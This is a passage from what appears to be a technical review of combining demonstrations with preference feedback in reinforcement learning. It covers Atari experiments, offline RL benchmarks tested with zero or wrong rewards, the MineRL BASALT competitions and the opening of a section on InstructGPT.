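To test whether the agent still needed the demonstrations after a good start, Ibarz and colleagues gradually reduced the imitation term to zero during training. Scores rose in Enduro, as the researchers had hoped, but fell as the term shrank in games that depended on demonstrations, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

They reported this in a few lines of an appendix on unsuccessful ideas, without figures, but it deserves more attention. In these two games the learned reward could not hold the score steady, though it should have been able to take over if the demonstrations had only helped the agent reach places worth judging. The demonstrations were still supplying part of the skill late in training. The experiment may understate their role because it removed only one of the ways they reached the agent.

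The distinction matters to anyone who reuses the method, as one team later did in a Minecraft competition. Summaries often describe the method as cloning followed by preference learning. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested that shorter version on eight Meta-World tasks with one demonstration and 100 labels. Average success was 41.5% with the cloning stage and 45.2% without it. When they instead used the demonstration to give more weight to the steps in each judged clip that resembled the expert's, the average rose to 62.1%. Their agents learned from a fixed set of recordings and could not practise, so the result is a poor guide to cloning in Atari, but it does show that the benefit of a demonstration depends heavily on how the training uses it.

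Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, also found an advantage in keeping demonstrations throughout training. Their method, LEOPARD, trains one reward model on preferences and demonstrations at the same time, and it beat a two-stage pipeline on all four tasks they tried. Some of the advantage may come from LEOPARD's other features, such as its use of rankings among the demonstrations. When they varied the mix of feedback, demonstrations alone worked best on two tasks and combinations with preferences on the other two.

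The margin cannot be the main reason that Ibarz and colleagues' combined agents fell short of the expert in six of the nine games. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, think the margin made the agents imitate too much, so that they often play much worse than the demonstrator despite thousands of comparisons. But Hester and colleagues' agents, which had the true score and no demonstrations, also fell short in all six games. Fading out the margin also made the combined agents worse in two of the six.

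In the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, Rohin Shah wrote that poor demonstrations "override" more accurate information from preferences. He found this surprising, since people are probably more reliable as judges than as players. His criticism fits Enduro better than Pong, which is a counterexample to the general claim because the expert's losing games did the agent no harm. Shah suggested using demonstrations as fully as possible, but detecting when they conflict with the preferences and then following the preferences. The phase-out experiment supports this, because a fixed timetable for reducing imitation helped in one kind of game and hurt in the other.

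### Human judges and a submarine that stayed down

Most of these results depend on a program that labels comparisons without ever making a mistake. A reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2018) worried that the program might be passing the game's own reward to the agent. Ibarz and colleagues note that 6,800 comparisons cover at most 340,000 steps, less than 1% of the agent's experience. Agents trained on the true score with the same demonstrations did better than those trained on the labels in seven of the nine games, so the labels conveyed the reward only imperfectly.

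Ibarz and colleagues also hired people to judge clips for the agents that had demonstrations, and ran each combination of game and number of labels once. Human labels gave similar results to the program's labels in most games, better results only in Beamrider, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

Some of the trouble arose because the judges tried to be helpful. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes gained by losing the ball and taking an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they punished deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, which created spots with a high learned reward where the agent stayed and repeated itself.

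The human judges mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. When the labelling program made errors at similar rates, performance fell only a little in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. The strongest case for an interaction between demonstrations and preferences therefore relies on more accurate labels than the human judges provided.

The timing of the labels also mattered. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes and scored far worse than the originals. If judging continues during training, a judge can mark down such behaviour as soon as it appears, a correction that a fixed set of recordings cannot provide.

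In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that has to surface for air. No agent learned to resurface under any condition, although the expert did so in the recordings and averaged 74,374 points. As in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the agents received no signal when a life or a game ended, and the program's labels included a penalty instead.

Ibarz and colleagues blame the missing endings. The penalty was small, and an agent that stayed underwater gained more from the extra time to shoot enemies than it lost. Comparisons also convey amounts poorly, since a clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 just as it loses to one worth 100. The reward model therefore undervalued bringing rescued divers to the surface. With the true score and the same demonstrations, Hester and colleagues' agent reached 12,362 points, compared with 500 for the combination of demonstrations and preferences.

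### The case for combining them

Ibarz and colleagues argue for combining demonstrations with preferences, and were not trying to prove that either deserved the credit. Demonstrations guide exploration, preferences let the agent improve on the demonstrator, and nobody has to write a reward function. Without demonstrations, the agent never scored better than a random player in some games, but with demonstrations and a little preference feedback it made at least some progress in every game.

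Comparing the human time involved strengthens their argument. At 750 labels an hour, 6,800 labels take about nine hours. The recordings for Montezuma's Revenge contain 17,949 steps at 15 a second, or about 20 minutes of play. In Q*bert, which had the longest recordings, 84 minutes of demonstrations and an hour and a half of labelling gave better results than nine hours of labelling alone. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given score. These figures exclude the time the tester had spent becoming an expert, and they apply only when someone can already play the game well.

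Another NeurIPS request was for a comparison in which people spent their labelling time recording extra demonstrations instead. The published paper doesn't include one. Nine hours of play would have produced about 27 times as much material as the existing recordings of Montezuma's Revenge. Some evidence suggests that the extra demonstrations would not have helped much. In the combined condition, a fifth of the demonstrations, typically one episode, improved scores considerably, and half worked about as well as all of them. But those agents also learned from preferences, so an agent that only imitates might have benefited more from the extra recordings.

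## Offline datasets that teach the task without any reward

The Atari agents of Ibarz and colleagues learned from recordings, but they could also practise in the game. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has to learn a policy from a fixed dataset of recorded steps, without any practice. Each step lists a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation. The approach is attractive in fields such as healthcare, where trial and error could hurt someone.

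To use preferences offline, researchers take the clips for comparison from the recorded dataset. They then use the reward model to assign a new reward to every step in the dataset and run an ordinary offline algorithm. The judge may compare only a few dozen clips, while the dataset may contain a million steps. If those steps mostly show a competent robot, the agent can learn a lot from them that the judge's answers did not provide.

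Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested how much an agent can learn from offline data without an informative reward. They took tasks from D4RL, a popular collection of offline datasets, and replaced the reward on every step with a constant, either zero or the dataset's average reward. An early version of the work, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), had already reported that on many of these tasks, agents trained this way did about as well as with the true reward, or better.

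### Scores with the reward removed

The table shows some results for the advantage-weighted regression algorithm, averaged over three runs. HalfCheetah is a simulated running robot. "Medium" recordings come from a partly trained agent and "random" ones from an agent acting at random. In the Maze2D recordings, a ball travels to one random destination after another, but the agent trained on them has to reach one particular goal.

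| Dataset | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Hopper-medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Hopper-random | 123 | 130 | 29 | 18 |
| HalfCheetah-random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 |
| Maze2D-medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |

On HalfCheetah-medium, removing all information from the reward lowered the agent's score by at most 5%. On Maze2D-medium, the agent trained without the true reward did worse than a random policy, because copying trajectories that lead to random places does not get the ball to the goal.

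### Why a zero reward leaves imitation

Advantage-weighted regression trains a policy to copy the recorded actions, but gives more weight to those that turned out well. It maximizes the average over the dataset of

log π(a|s) × exp((R − V(s)) / β).

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes the recorded action a in situation s, R is the total reward that followed in the recording, and V(s) is the total reward expected from that situation. The difference R − V(s) is the advantage, and β sets how much the advantage matters.

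Suppose the dataset contains two actions from the same situation, one followed by a total reward of 10 and the other by 6, so V(s) is 8. With β at 1, the weights are exp(2), or 7.39, and exp(−2), or 0.14, so the better action counts about 55 times as much. If every reward is zero, both totals and V(s) are zero. Each action then has a weight of exp(0), or 1, and the formula reduces to the average of log π(a|s), which is what behavioural cloning maximizes.

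A constant reward has the same effect if all the recordings are the same length. If some end early, a positive constant gives more weight to actions from the longer ones, so the endings provide information, as they do when an agent learns by practice. The scores fit this account. Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls, and the constant reward beat the zero reward on all five Hopper datasets. HalfCheetah's episodes always last 1,000 steps, and neither reward was consistently better. A zero reward is therefore the stricter control for this algorithm.

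Other offline algorithms also keep the agent close to the recordings because an agent easily overvalues untried actions, which is why Hester and colleagues added their imitation term. But the algorithms differ in how strongly they restrict the agent. On HalfCheetah-medium-replay, which contains the practice of a partly trained agent, advantage-weighted regression scored 4,138 with the true reward and 3,830 with zero reward. On the same recordings, conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers its value estimates for unrecorded actions, scored 5,603 with the true reward and −512 with zero reward. Whether a dataset can teach the task by itself therefore also depends on the algorithm.

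Shin and colleagues conclude that an agent with only expert recordings doesn't need a reward. Advantage-weighted regression is poor evidence for this on HalfCheetah, because it scored just 468 on the expert dataset even with the true reward. BEAR, another algorithm they tested, is much better evidence. It scored 11,329 with the true reward, 11,269 with a constant reward and 10,628 with zero reward.

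### How much was left for the preferences

To find tasks on which a learned reward could make a difference, Shin and colleagues calculated a degradation percentage for each dataset:

degradation = max(true − best, 0) / (true − worst) × 100%.

"True" is the score with the true reward. "Best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest of the constant-reward, zero-reward and random-policy scores. For Maze2D-medium, this gives (134.6 − 44.8) / (134.6 − 30.5), or 86.3%. For HalfCheetah-random, it gives (11.0 + 48.3) / (11.0 + 285.8), or 20.0%. The result is 2.5% for HalfCheetah-medium and zero for Hopper-medium.

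They set the threshold at 20% and kept five tasks: two mazes, a traffic simulation, HalfCheetah-random and a robot-arm task called Kitchen-complete. The two weakest choices are debatable. HalfCheetah-random is just under the threshold, at 19.98% before rounding. For Kitchen-complete, the paper prints a degradation of 25%, but the rounded scores are 0.3 with both the true reward and zero reward, which gives 0%. Rounding could explain that discrepancy, but not the 16.7% degradation printed for a related task, Kitchen-mixed, where the score was higher with the constant reward than with the true one.

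Shin and colleagues then trained agents on rewards learned from synthetic preference labels. They trained seven reward models at once and requested labels for the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. They reported results on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an agent trained on the true reward. We can use the scores above to put the uninformative rewards on the same scale.

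| Dataset | Reward learned from preferences | Constant reward | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-medium | 103 | 97 | 95 |
| Hopper-medium | 94 | 104 | 83 |
| Maze2D-medium | 86 | −16 | −11 |

The highest score in the first column is for HalfCheetah-medium, but the preferences added at most 8 points there. On Hopper-medium, a constant reward did better than the learned one. The score for Maze2D-medium is the lowest of the three, but it is the only one clearly due to the preferences, and it took just 15 comparisons.

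### Behaviours absent from the recordings

The strongest evidence for preference learning comes from tasks that none of the recordings show. Shin and colleagues had recordings of a ball moving between random points in an open maze, but no recording contained a complete lap. One of the researchers compared clips and preferred those in which the ball moved counter-clockwise. The trained agent combined pieces of different journeys to circle the maze continuously. The researchers say only that this took a small number of comparisons. In another maze, 25 comparisons taught an agent to avoid a forbidden area on its way to the goal.

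They also recorded 1,000 attempts by a random controller at CartPole, in which a cart moves along a track with a pole hinged to it. Every attempt lasted 200 steps, so nothing could be learned from when an attempt ended. From these recordings they trained three agents with different preferences. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 200, in which each agent showed the preferred behaviour.

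| Preferred behaviour | In the recordings | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing the pole | 23 | 111 |
| Spinning it clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Spinning it counter-clockwise | 72 | 190 |

There was no zero-reward run here, but it is hardly necessary, because cloning a random controller would produce roughly the figures in the first column. The same recordings also produced agents that spin the pole in opposite directions, so the difference between those agents must come from the preferences.

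A small study with six recruits suggests that people can provide such preferences. Each recruit compared 100 pairs of clips from Maze2D-medium, and the researchers trained agents on 15 of each person's answers. The agents averaged 117 points, compared with 134.6 with the true reward and 34.5 with zero reward. All six also succeeded in teaching the counter-clockwise orbit.

### Staying inside the recordings

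Copying can explain why an agent with no useful reward performs as well as the recordings it learned from, but not why it would do better. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found agents that outperformed their recordings. They tried three wrong rewards: zero, random numbers (a control since used with language models) and the true reward with its sign reversed. In the Hopper-medium recordings, the robot stays up for an average of 457 steps out of a possible 1,000, and an agent trained to copy them stayed up for 541. Agents trained with an algorithm called ATAC stayed up for 808 steps with the true reward and between 998 and 1,000 with each of the wrong ones. The robot hardly ever fell even with the reversed reward, which penalized both staying up and moving forward.

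Li and colleagues attribute this result to the combination of a pessimistic algorithm and what the dataset covers. A pessimistic algorithm gives a low value to anything the recordings don't cover. A Hopper recording stops when the robot falls, so the dataset contains nothing about what comes next. The algorithm therefore gives low values to actions that lead towards a fall and higher values to those after which the recordings continue. The agent learns to stay up because that keeps it in situations the recordings cover, a tendency they call a survival instinct.

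They also prove a version of the claim. Under certain conditions, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm comes close to solving a constrained problem, which is to collect as much of the given reward as possible without leaving the situations and actions in the dataset. If every policy that meets this constraint is good at the task, the choice of reward hardly matters.

A small grid world shows how this differs from cloning. The agent must reach a key and avoid lava, and the recordings stop early whenever someone touches the lava. A cloned agent failed because it copied the bad moves along with the good ones. A pessimistic agent solved the task with each of the three wrong rewards, because only the routes to the key could continue indefinitely.

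The theory also predicts where wrong rewards should fail, and the experimental results are largely consistent with it. In HalfCheetah, where all recordings have the same length, agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than cloned agents. The medium-replay datasets for Hopper and Walker2d, a two-legged walker, contain many different ways of staying up, and agents trained on them with wrong rewards generally did worse than those trained with the true reward. The reward matters more when the recordings are more varied, which fits what Shin and colleagues found in the mazes.

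Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents, using five algorithms on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 Meta-World tasks. For most algorithms, they chose the settings separately for each wrong reward, trying up to four combinations and keeping the one with the best true score. This complicates the results, because some information about the task reached the agents through the tuning.

They also deleted the final step of each fall from the Hopper and Walker2d datasets when they used wrong rewards, but not in the main runs with the true reward. This deletion caused most of CQL's collapse on Walker2d-medium. CQL stayed up for 991 steps with the true reward and the falls included, 130 with the true reward and the falls deleted, and 105 with zero reward and the falls deleted. ATAC's result on Hopper-medium is more reliable, because deleting the falls changed its true-reward figure only from 808 to 840.

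Li and colleagues added endings to Meta-World themselves. Successful attempts stopped at the goal with a marker that the algorithm treats as lasting forever, while failures timed out after 500 steps. With these endings, ATAC generally matched or beat behavior cloning when trained with wrong rewards. They note that data from the original Meta-World, which lacks these endings, doesn't generally have the same bias.

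They recommend testing offline algorithms with wrong rewards as well as the true one, and propose using the results to score each dataset:

estimated bias = J* / max(J* − J_min, 0).

J* is an estimate of the best possible score, and J_min is the lowest score among the agents trained on the three wrong rewards. If J* is 100 and J_min is 80, the bias is 5. If J_min is 20, the bias is 1.25. Two expert datasets, for Hopper and Walker2d, had infinite bias with ATAC because even the worst of the three agents reached J*. The zero-reward score is often more useful than the bias for judging preference learning, because a dataset can have a low bias just because the agent trained on the reversed reward did badly, even if an agent trained with zero reward would have done well.

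### Which tasks researchers use now

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) report in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that most papers on offline preference learning had still tested their methods mainly on D4RL. They made new datasets from Meta-World and the DeepMind Control Suite and checked each one with the three wrong rewards. On Box Close, agents succeeded 93.4% of the time with the true reward and 0.5% with zero reward. On Drawer Open, the figures were 100% and 25.7%, so with some datasets agents could still succeed fairly often without any reward.

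Methods performed differently on these datasets. With 1,000 synthetic labels on Box Close, agents trained with a standard reward model succeeded 17% of the time. The new method, which sorts clips into ranked lists instead of comparing separate pairs, reached 89%. Since the zero-reward agent almost never succeeded, nearly all of that 89% depended on the labels.

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use the older tasks. *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses human and synthetic labels for D4RL and includes a comparison with the true reward on Hopper. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) uses human labels for Hopper and Walker2d replay datasets, among others. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses medium-replay and medium-expert datasets with mostly synthetic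 labels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) uses D4RL and a related collection, V-D4RL, to test a method for choosing which pairs of clips to ask about.

The replay datasets are a better choice than most of D4RL's running tasks, but a method can still do well on them without an informative reward. In Shin and colleagues' experiments, advantage-weighted regression scored 1,046 on Hopper's replay dataset with the true reward and 1,127 with a constant reward. Matching the true reward's score on such a task is weak evidence for a preference method unless an uninformative reward scores clearly lower.

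At least one recent paper, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, moved its main evaluation away from D4RL specifically to avoid the survival instinct. Its new datasets come from agents that explored without pursuing any task. On two walking tasks, it also tried setting the weight of the preference loss to zero, and the method did better with every nonzero weight tested.

For researchers who stay with D4RL, a zero-reward control needs no new recordings or labels, only some extra training runs.

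## Hand-coded skills in the Minecraft human-feedback competitions

Rohin Shah, who commented on the Atari experiments in the Alignment Newsletter, thought that preference learning lacked good benchmarks, so in 2021 he and others set up a competition to provide one. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) explained in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal* that existing tests often reveal the goal. In many Atari games, a bad move gets the agent killed or stuck, so an agent driven only by curiosity can reach a high score. The organizers chose Minecraft, a game of digging, building and exploring, because people pursue many different goals in it and little in the game indicates which one an agent should pursue.

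The competition, BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks), ran in 2021 and 2022 with the same four tasks:

- Find a cave and end the episode inside it.
- Build a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it.
- Build an animal pen next to a village house and get two animals of the same kind into it.
- Build a house in the style of the village without damaging the village.

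The agents received no reward for any of these tasks. The organizers supplied human demonstrations of each task, and teams could use up to four days of computing and ten hours of live human feedback to train all four agents. Teams could use almost any method that did not extract hidden information from the game.

Human judges then watched pairs of videos and chose the agent that had done the task better. The organizers converted these choices into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system for competitive games. They rescaled the scores so that the average entry on each task got about zero, and ranked teams by their average over the four tasks. The judges' comparisons played no part in training the agents.

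Both competitions had "human feedback" in their titles, but the organizers used the term for any information about what people want, including demonstrations. A team could therefore win without using preference feedback, as the winners did in both years.

### The top three in 2021

Ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks. The table shows scores for the top three teams and the organizers' behavioural cloning baseline, from *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* by Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022).

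| Task | KAIROS | Obsidian | NotYourRL | Cloning baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | −0.26 |
| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.43 |
| Pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.21 |

None of the top three teams used the live human feedback they were entitled to. The gaps between them were small enough that a second round of judging might have changed their order.

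KAIROS relied on a state machine, a hand-written list of stages with rules for moving from one to the next. In the waterfall task, the agent first searches for a mountain. Engineers scripted everything after the search. Once the agent reaches the top, it stacks blocks for extra height, looks down, empties its water bucket, walks away, turns around and takes the picture.

Two parts of the agent learned from people. A navigation policy cloned the movements in the demonstrations, and an image classifier detected when the agent was at the top of a mountain, inside a cave or looking at animals, and passed the result to the state machine. The team trained the classifier on 81,888 labelled images. Labelling them at one image a second would take almost 23 hours, but the ten-hour limit applied only to live feedback during training.

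Scripts helped most with the waterfall task because behavioral cloning handles rare but decisive actions badly. The baseline agent learned to walk up to waterfalls but usually didn't make any, presumably because pouring water is a tiny fraction of what people do in the recordings. KAIROS won because of this task. Its average over the other three tasks is −0.05, which would have put it fourth.

Obsidian trained its agent on demonstrations and practice in the game, with no extra labels. Its algorithm, IQ-Learn, learns action values that explain the demonstrators' choices, and these values imply both a reward and a policy. The team also gave the agent a memory, which helped it stay near a new waterfall and end the episode instead of wandering off. Obsidian finished only 0.06 points behind KAIROS, so a team didn't need scripted skills to do well in 2021.

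NotYourRL was the only one of the three to try preference learning, using the Atari method of Ibarz and colleagues. The team ran short of time to collect human judgements, so it used a program to label the clips, preferring human play to the agent's, the agent's to random play, and later clips to earlier ones. The reward model learned to predict these labels with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but training on its reward produced no visible improvement. The team therefore submitted the network it had trained by imitation alone.

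The team attributes the result to clips that were easy to tell apart but revealed too little about the task. A model can learn to recognize human play without learning what makes a good animal pen. The team expected real human judgements to work better. The result is evidence against these automatic labels, but it provides little evidence about preferences that people would have given.

Members of KAIROS later tested similar labels on a simpler Minecraft task, chopping trees. In *DIP-RL*, Novoseller, Goecks and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model to prefer clips from 25 demonstrations to the agent's own clips. They compared this with SQIL, an imitation method that instead gives each demonstrated step a reward of 1 and each of the agent's own steps a reward of 0. SQIL collected 13.8% more logs per episode on average, although the preference method's best episode matched the human maximum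 of four. Each method was trained only once, so this is weak evidence of a difference, but it gives no sign that turning demonstrations into preferences works better than using them directly.

### How much of KAIROS's success came from engineering

The KAIROS team also measured what its learned navigation had contributed. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks*, compared four kinds of player:

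- The cloning agent learned everything from the demonstrations.
- The engineered agent had the state machine, the scripts and the classifier, but explored by moving at random.
- The hybrid agent, which was the competition entry, had the cloned navigation policy as well.
- The human videos came from the competition's demonstrations.

Seven people made 268 comparisons between videos. The table shows each player's TrueSkill rating for how well it completed the task. These ratings are on TrueSkill's original scale, so they can't be compared with the leaderboard scores above.

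| Task | Cloning | Engineered | Hybrid | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 24.32 | 24.29 | 25.14 | 32.90 |
| Waterfall | 15.16 | 23.16 | 26.53 | 24.39 |
| Pen | 21.87 | 23.56 | 26.49 | 33.89 |
| House | 19.83 | 25.81 | 23.81 | 39.05 |
| Average | 20.30 | 24.21 | 25.49 | 32.56 |

On average, the hybrid agent beat cloning by 5.19 points and the engineered agent beat it by 3.91. The engineered agent therefore achieved about 75% of the hybrid's gain without learned navigation. The remaining 1.28 points are within the stated uncertainty, which is 1.46 for the engineered agent and 1.40 for the hybrid, so the navigation policy may have added little or nothing.

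The results behind the 75% figure differ greatly between tasks. Engineering brought no gain on the cave task, which is mostly exploration. It brought 8.00 of the 11.37 points gained on the waterfall task. On the house task, the engineered agent scored 2 points higher than the hybrid, although this gap is also uncertain.

Hand-written code deserves only part of the credit for the 3.91 points. The engineered agent also used the classifier, which had learned from human-labelled images, and it built its pens and houses by repeating a human builder's recorded actions. Testing the engineered agent without the classifier would have helped to separate these contributions, but the team didn't do so.

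The cloning agent is also a separate system rather than the hybrid with its scripts removed, so the comparison isn't an ordinary ablation. TrueSkill points measure who tends to beat whom, so they don't translate directly into success rates. The human rating on the waterfall is also a poor upper limit, because some of the recorded players were unable or unwilling to do the task as described.

None of these uncertainties leaves any credit for preference feedback, because no agent in the comparison had learned from any.

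### Scripts win again in 2022

The second competition focused on fine-tuning a large pretrained model with human feedback. The organizers provided hundreds of hours of demonstrations and VPT (Video PreTraining), an OpenAI model trained to play Minecraft from recordings of people, so teams could start with an agent that could already move around the world. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* by Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) reports the main results.

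| Entry | Approach | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Two expert players | Human play | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp | Scripts, image detectors and a fine-tuned VPT for movement | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | Copying actions from similar recorded situations | 0.13 |
| voggite | Cloning with some hand-coded triggers | 0.06 |
| Baseline | Cloning with VPT | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation combined with human preferences | −0.36 |
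| KABasalt | Imitation, with a reward model from preferences as the aim | −0.38 |
| Random agent | Random actions | −1.35 |

The organizers hoped that scoring four different tasks would discourage teams from hard-coding solutions. GoUp noticed that in all four, the agent walks around, finds a suitable place or object, and then does the job. The team trained detectors on about 26,000 labelled images to recognize caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. It then scripted most of the rest, including separate routines for a house's pillars, walls and doors. As with KAIROS the year before, the scripts helped most with building. GoUp scored 1.21 on the waterfall and 1.11 on the house, but UniTeam, which used no scripted skills, beat it at finding caves.

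KAIROS abandoned its state machine in 2022 and tried to learn from preferences. People compared videos of the agent attempting the tasks, and a reward model learned from their choices. The training loss combined this reward with IQ-Learn's imitation of the demonstrations, a cloning penalty and a penalty for changing the policy too quickly.

KABasalt planned to train with a reward model after an initial phase of imitation and preference learning. The team's main achievement was software that connected VPT to standard libraries for this kind of training, and it was still developing its method after the competition. KABasalt's score is therefore weaker evidence about preference learning than KAIROS's.

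Both teams did about as well as the cloning baseline. KAIROS scored slightly higher than the baseline on the cave and house tasks and slightly lower on the other two. The scores provide no evidence that preferences helped, but differences of 0.04 and 0.06 points are far too small to show that preferences hurt performance.

### Why the leaderboards say little about preferences

The leaderboards show that scripts and imitation were enough to win under the competition's limits, but not what preferences would have added to the winning agents, because no team submitted the same agent with and without preference learning. Few teams tried learning from preferences. In 2021, only about five teams used a method of their own instead of modifying the cloning baseline. The 2022 baseline also used cloning, so teams that wanted to learn from preferences had to build much more themselves than teams that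 wanted to imitate, which could start from working code.

The compute limits were severe for reinforcement learning with a large model. In 2022, the organizers retrained the finalists' agents on one Nvidia K80 graphics card for up to four days across all four tasks. In 2021, KAIROS had already ruled out reinforcement learning directly from images, partly because of the time limit.

Ten hours of feedback may also have been too little. In *BEDD*, a benchmark based on the 2022 competition, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) report that judges spent 273 hours on 3,049 comparisons, or more than five minutes each. At that rate, ten hours would produce about 110 comparisons, fewer than 30 per task. The judges also answered detailed questions and explained their choices, so a team could have worked faster. At the pace Ibarz and colleagues reported for short clips, people could have made about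 7,500 judgements in ten hours, but a short clip seldom shows whether someone has built a good house.

The organizers knew that a team could score well without doing the research they wanted to encourage. Banning hand-coding, as a related Minecraft competition had tried to do, would have forced them to keep deciding what counted as a violation. They also wanted the rules to resemble real life, where developers can use whatever works. As a compromise, they allowed almost any method and gave separate prizes for research. KAIROS and KABasalt each won a research prize in 2022, and the organizers cited KAIROS as a team that had followed the competition's intent even though doing so lowered its score.

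Most agents were also too weak for the judges' taste to matter much. The tasks call for a beautiful waterfall and a house in the local style because such qualities are hard to put into a reward. In the *BEDD* data, however, GoUp made waterfalls at close to the human rate but did poorly on their location and the quality of the picture. GoUp won because its scripts completed the basic task, which most rivals couldn't do. Learning from preferences might have improved the choice of location, but only for an agent that could already make a waterfall.

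### Later Minecraft agents

In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced an agent called Mirror and compared it with several of the 2022 entries. They measured success directly instead of ranking the agents against one another.

| Agent | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| GoUp | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
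| Mirror | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| UniTeam | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KAIROS (2022) | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloning with VPT | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The agents' scores are all multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that each had eleven attempts per task. KAIROS and cloning, which both scored 27%, would then have succeeded three times each. The two were also nearly level on the leaderboard.

Mirror has a video model that predicts what an expert would see next, and a second network that identifies the action that would produce that view. The video model was trained on about 2,900 hours of human play and then on demonstrations of each task, without any record of which keys the players had pressed. The second network was trained from scratch on five hours of Mirror's own play. Mirror used no reward and no preferences, yet it more than doubled GoUp's success at finding caves and equalled it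 on waterfalls. More could therefore be learned from demonstrations than the 2022 agents had learned.

GoUp is still the only agent in the comparison to succeed at the pen or the house. Its 91% success rate on the house is a pass-or-fail measure, which can miss large differences in quality. The 2022 judges rated its houses well below those of the expert players.

Preferences have worked better in Minecraft when the agent already had the necessary skills. In *Preference Goal Tuning*, Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024) took pretrained agents that receive instructions as a list of numbers, froze each agent, and adjusted only the numbers. For each task they collected roughly a hundred attempts, paired the best with the worst, and applied direct preference optimization. As a control, they cloned the best attempts without using the worst.

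On an obsidian-collection task, the original agent succeeded 42.0% of the time. Training on preference pairs raised this to 57.2%, while cloning the preferred attempts lowered it to 18.2%. Preference pairs also did better than cloning on the other three tasks in the comparison, and again on all four when the researchers retrained the whole network. The competitions lacked this kind of comparison, in which both methods start from the same agent and the same good attempts. But the rejected attempts may not explain the whole difference, because direct preference optimization also discourages large changes from the starting point and plain cloning does not.

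Most of the labels came from the game's own rewards, so the experiment is better evidence about learning from pairs than about human judgement. Zhao and colleagues also left out tasks that the original agent never completed, and they acknowledge that their method needs some successful attempts. Every learned agent in the comparison with Mirror failed at the pen and the house every time. People could still have compared how far each attempt got, but they would have had no finished pen or house to choose.

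## Demonstrations before comparisons in InstructGPT, WebGPT and book summaries

InstructGPT, WebGPT and a system for summarizing books, all released by OpenAI in 2021 and 2022, did much to persuade people that human feedback works on language models. All three learned from demonstrations before they learned from comparisons, and this order became standard. In the critical review *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) complain that RLHF's original design choices still shape most of what people understand about it.

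### InstructGPT and its baselines

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built InstructGPT from GPT-3, a model that had only learned to continue text from the internet. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to some of the roughly 13,000 prompts used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They also ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. A reward model learned from these rankings, and reinforcement learning then used another 31,000 prompts without any human labels.

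The reinforcement learning algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), and Ouyang and colleagues use its name for the resulting models. PPO made the models worse at some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. In a second version, PPO-ptx, they therefore added a term to the drift-penalized reward:

γ × (average of log π(x) over passages x from the pretraining data).

This term rewards the model for predicting ordinary internet text, so it is a form of imitation, with internet text as the demonstrations. It repaired much of the damage, while strengthening the drift penalty did not fully restore the reading comprehension scores. The contractors liked the two versions about equally, so their judgements alone would not have shown that the term was protecting other skills. The name InstructGPT normally refers to PPO-ptx.

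The table shows how often contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model, which has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to other models of the same size.

| Compared with | Feedback that only InstructGPT had trained on | InstructGPT preferred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Demonstrations and preferences | 85% |
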